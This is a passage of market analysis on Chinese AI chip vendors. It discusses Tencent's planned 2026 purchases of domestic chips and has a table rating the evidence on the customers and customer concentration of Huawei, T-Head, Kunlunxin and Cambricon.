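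Tencent's plans show how hard it is to tell whether companies buy Chinese chips because of policy or by choice. Its executives said in June 2026 that it would bring in more Chinese chips in the second half of the year, for its own use and for outside customers, according to 东方财富网. Unlike Alibaba and Baidu, Tencent would buy many of them from companies it doesn't control, such as Kunlunxin, so its orders would be better evidence that the chips are competitive with other Chinese products. But the orders wouldn't show that Tencent preferred them to Nvidia's. Once the cards were installed, Tencent could switch them between its own models and its cloud customers without any new shipment.

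The table covers the evidence for 2025, except where it gives another date. Italics mark inferences.

| Vendor | Main customers or users | In-house share | Customer concentration | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Telecom operators and technology companies; *government computing centres*; ByteDance and Alibaba reported for 2026 | Unknown; includes Huawei's own cloud | Unknown | Weak: few named buyers and no contract sizes |
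| T-Head | Alibaba, which rents chips to State Grid, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, XPeng and others | *Nearly all cards go to Alibaba*; it uses less than 40% of capacity for its own work (May 2026) | *One main direct buyer*, but over 400 cloud clients | Good for rental; moderate for the 60%, which is Alibaba's own figure |
| Kunlunxin | Baidu, China Southern Power Grid, China Merchants Bank, Geely and vivo; Tencent reported in 2026 | About 60% of revenue from Baidu, or under 50% by a less reliable account | High: Baidu is the largest customer | Moderate: named customers, but no public listing documents |
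| Cambricon | ByteDance, according to analysts and business columns | None | *High* | Strong for outside sales; moderate for ByteDance, with no order size |
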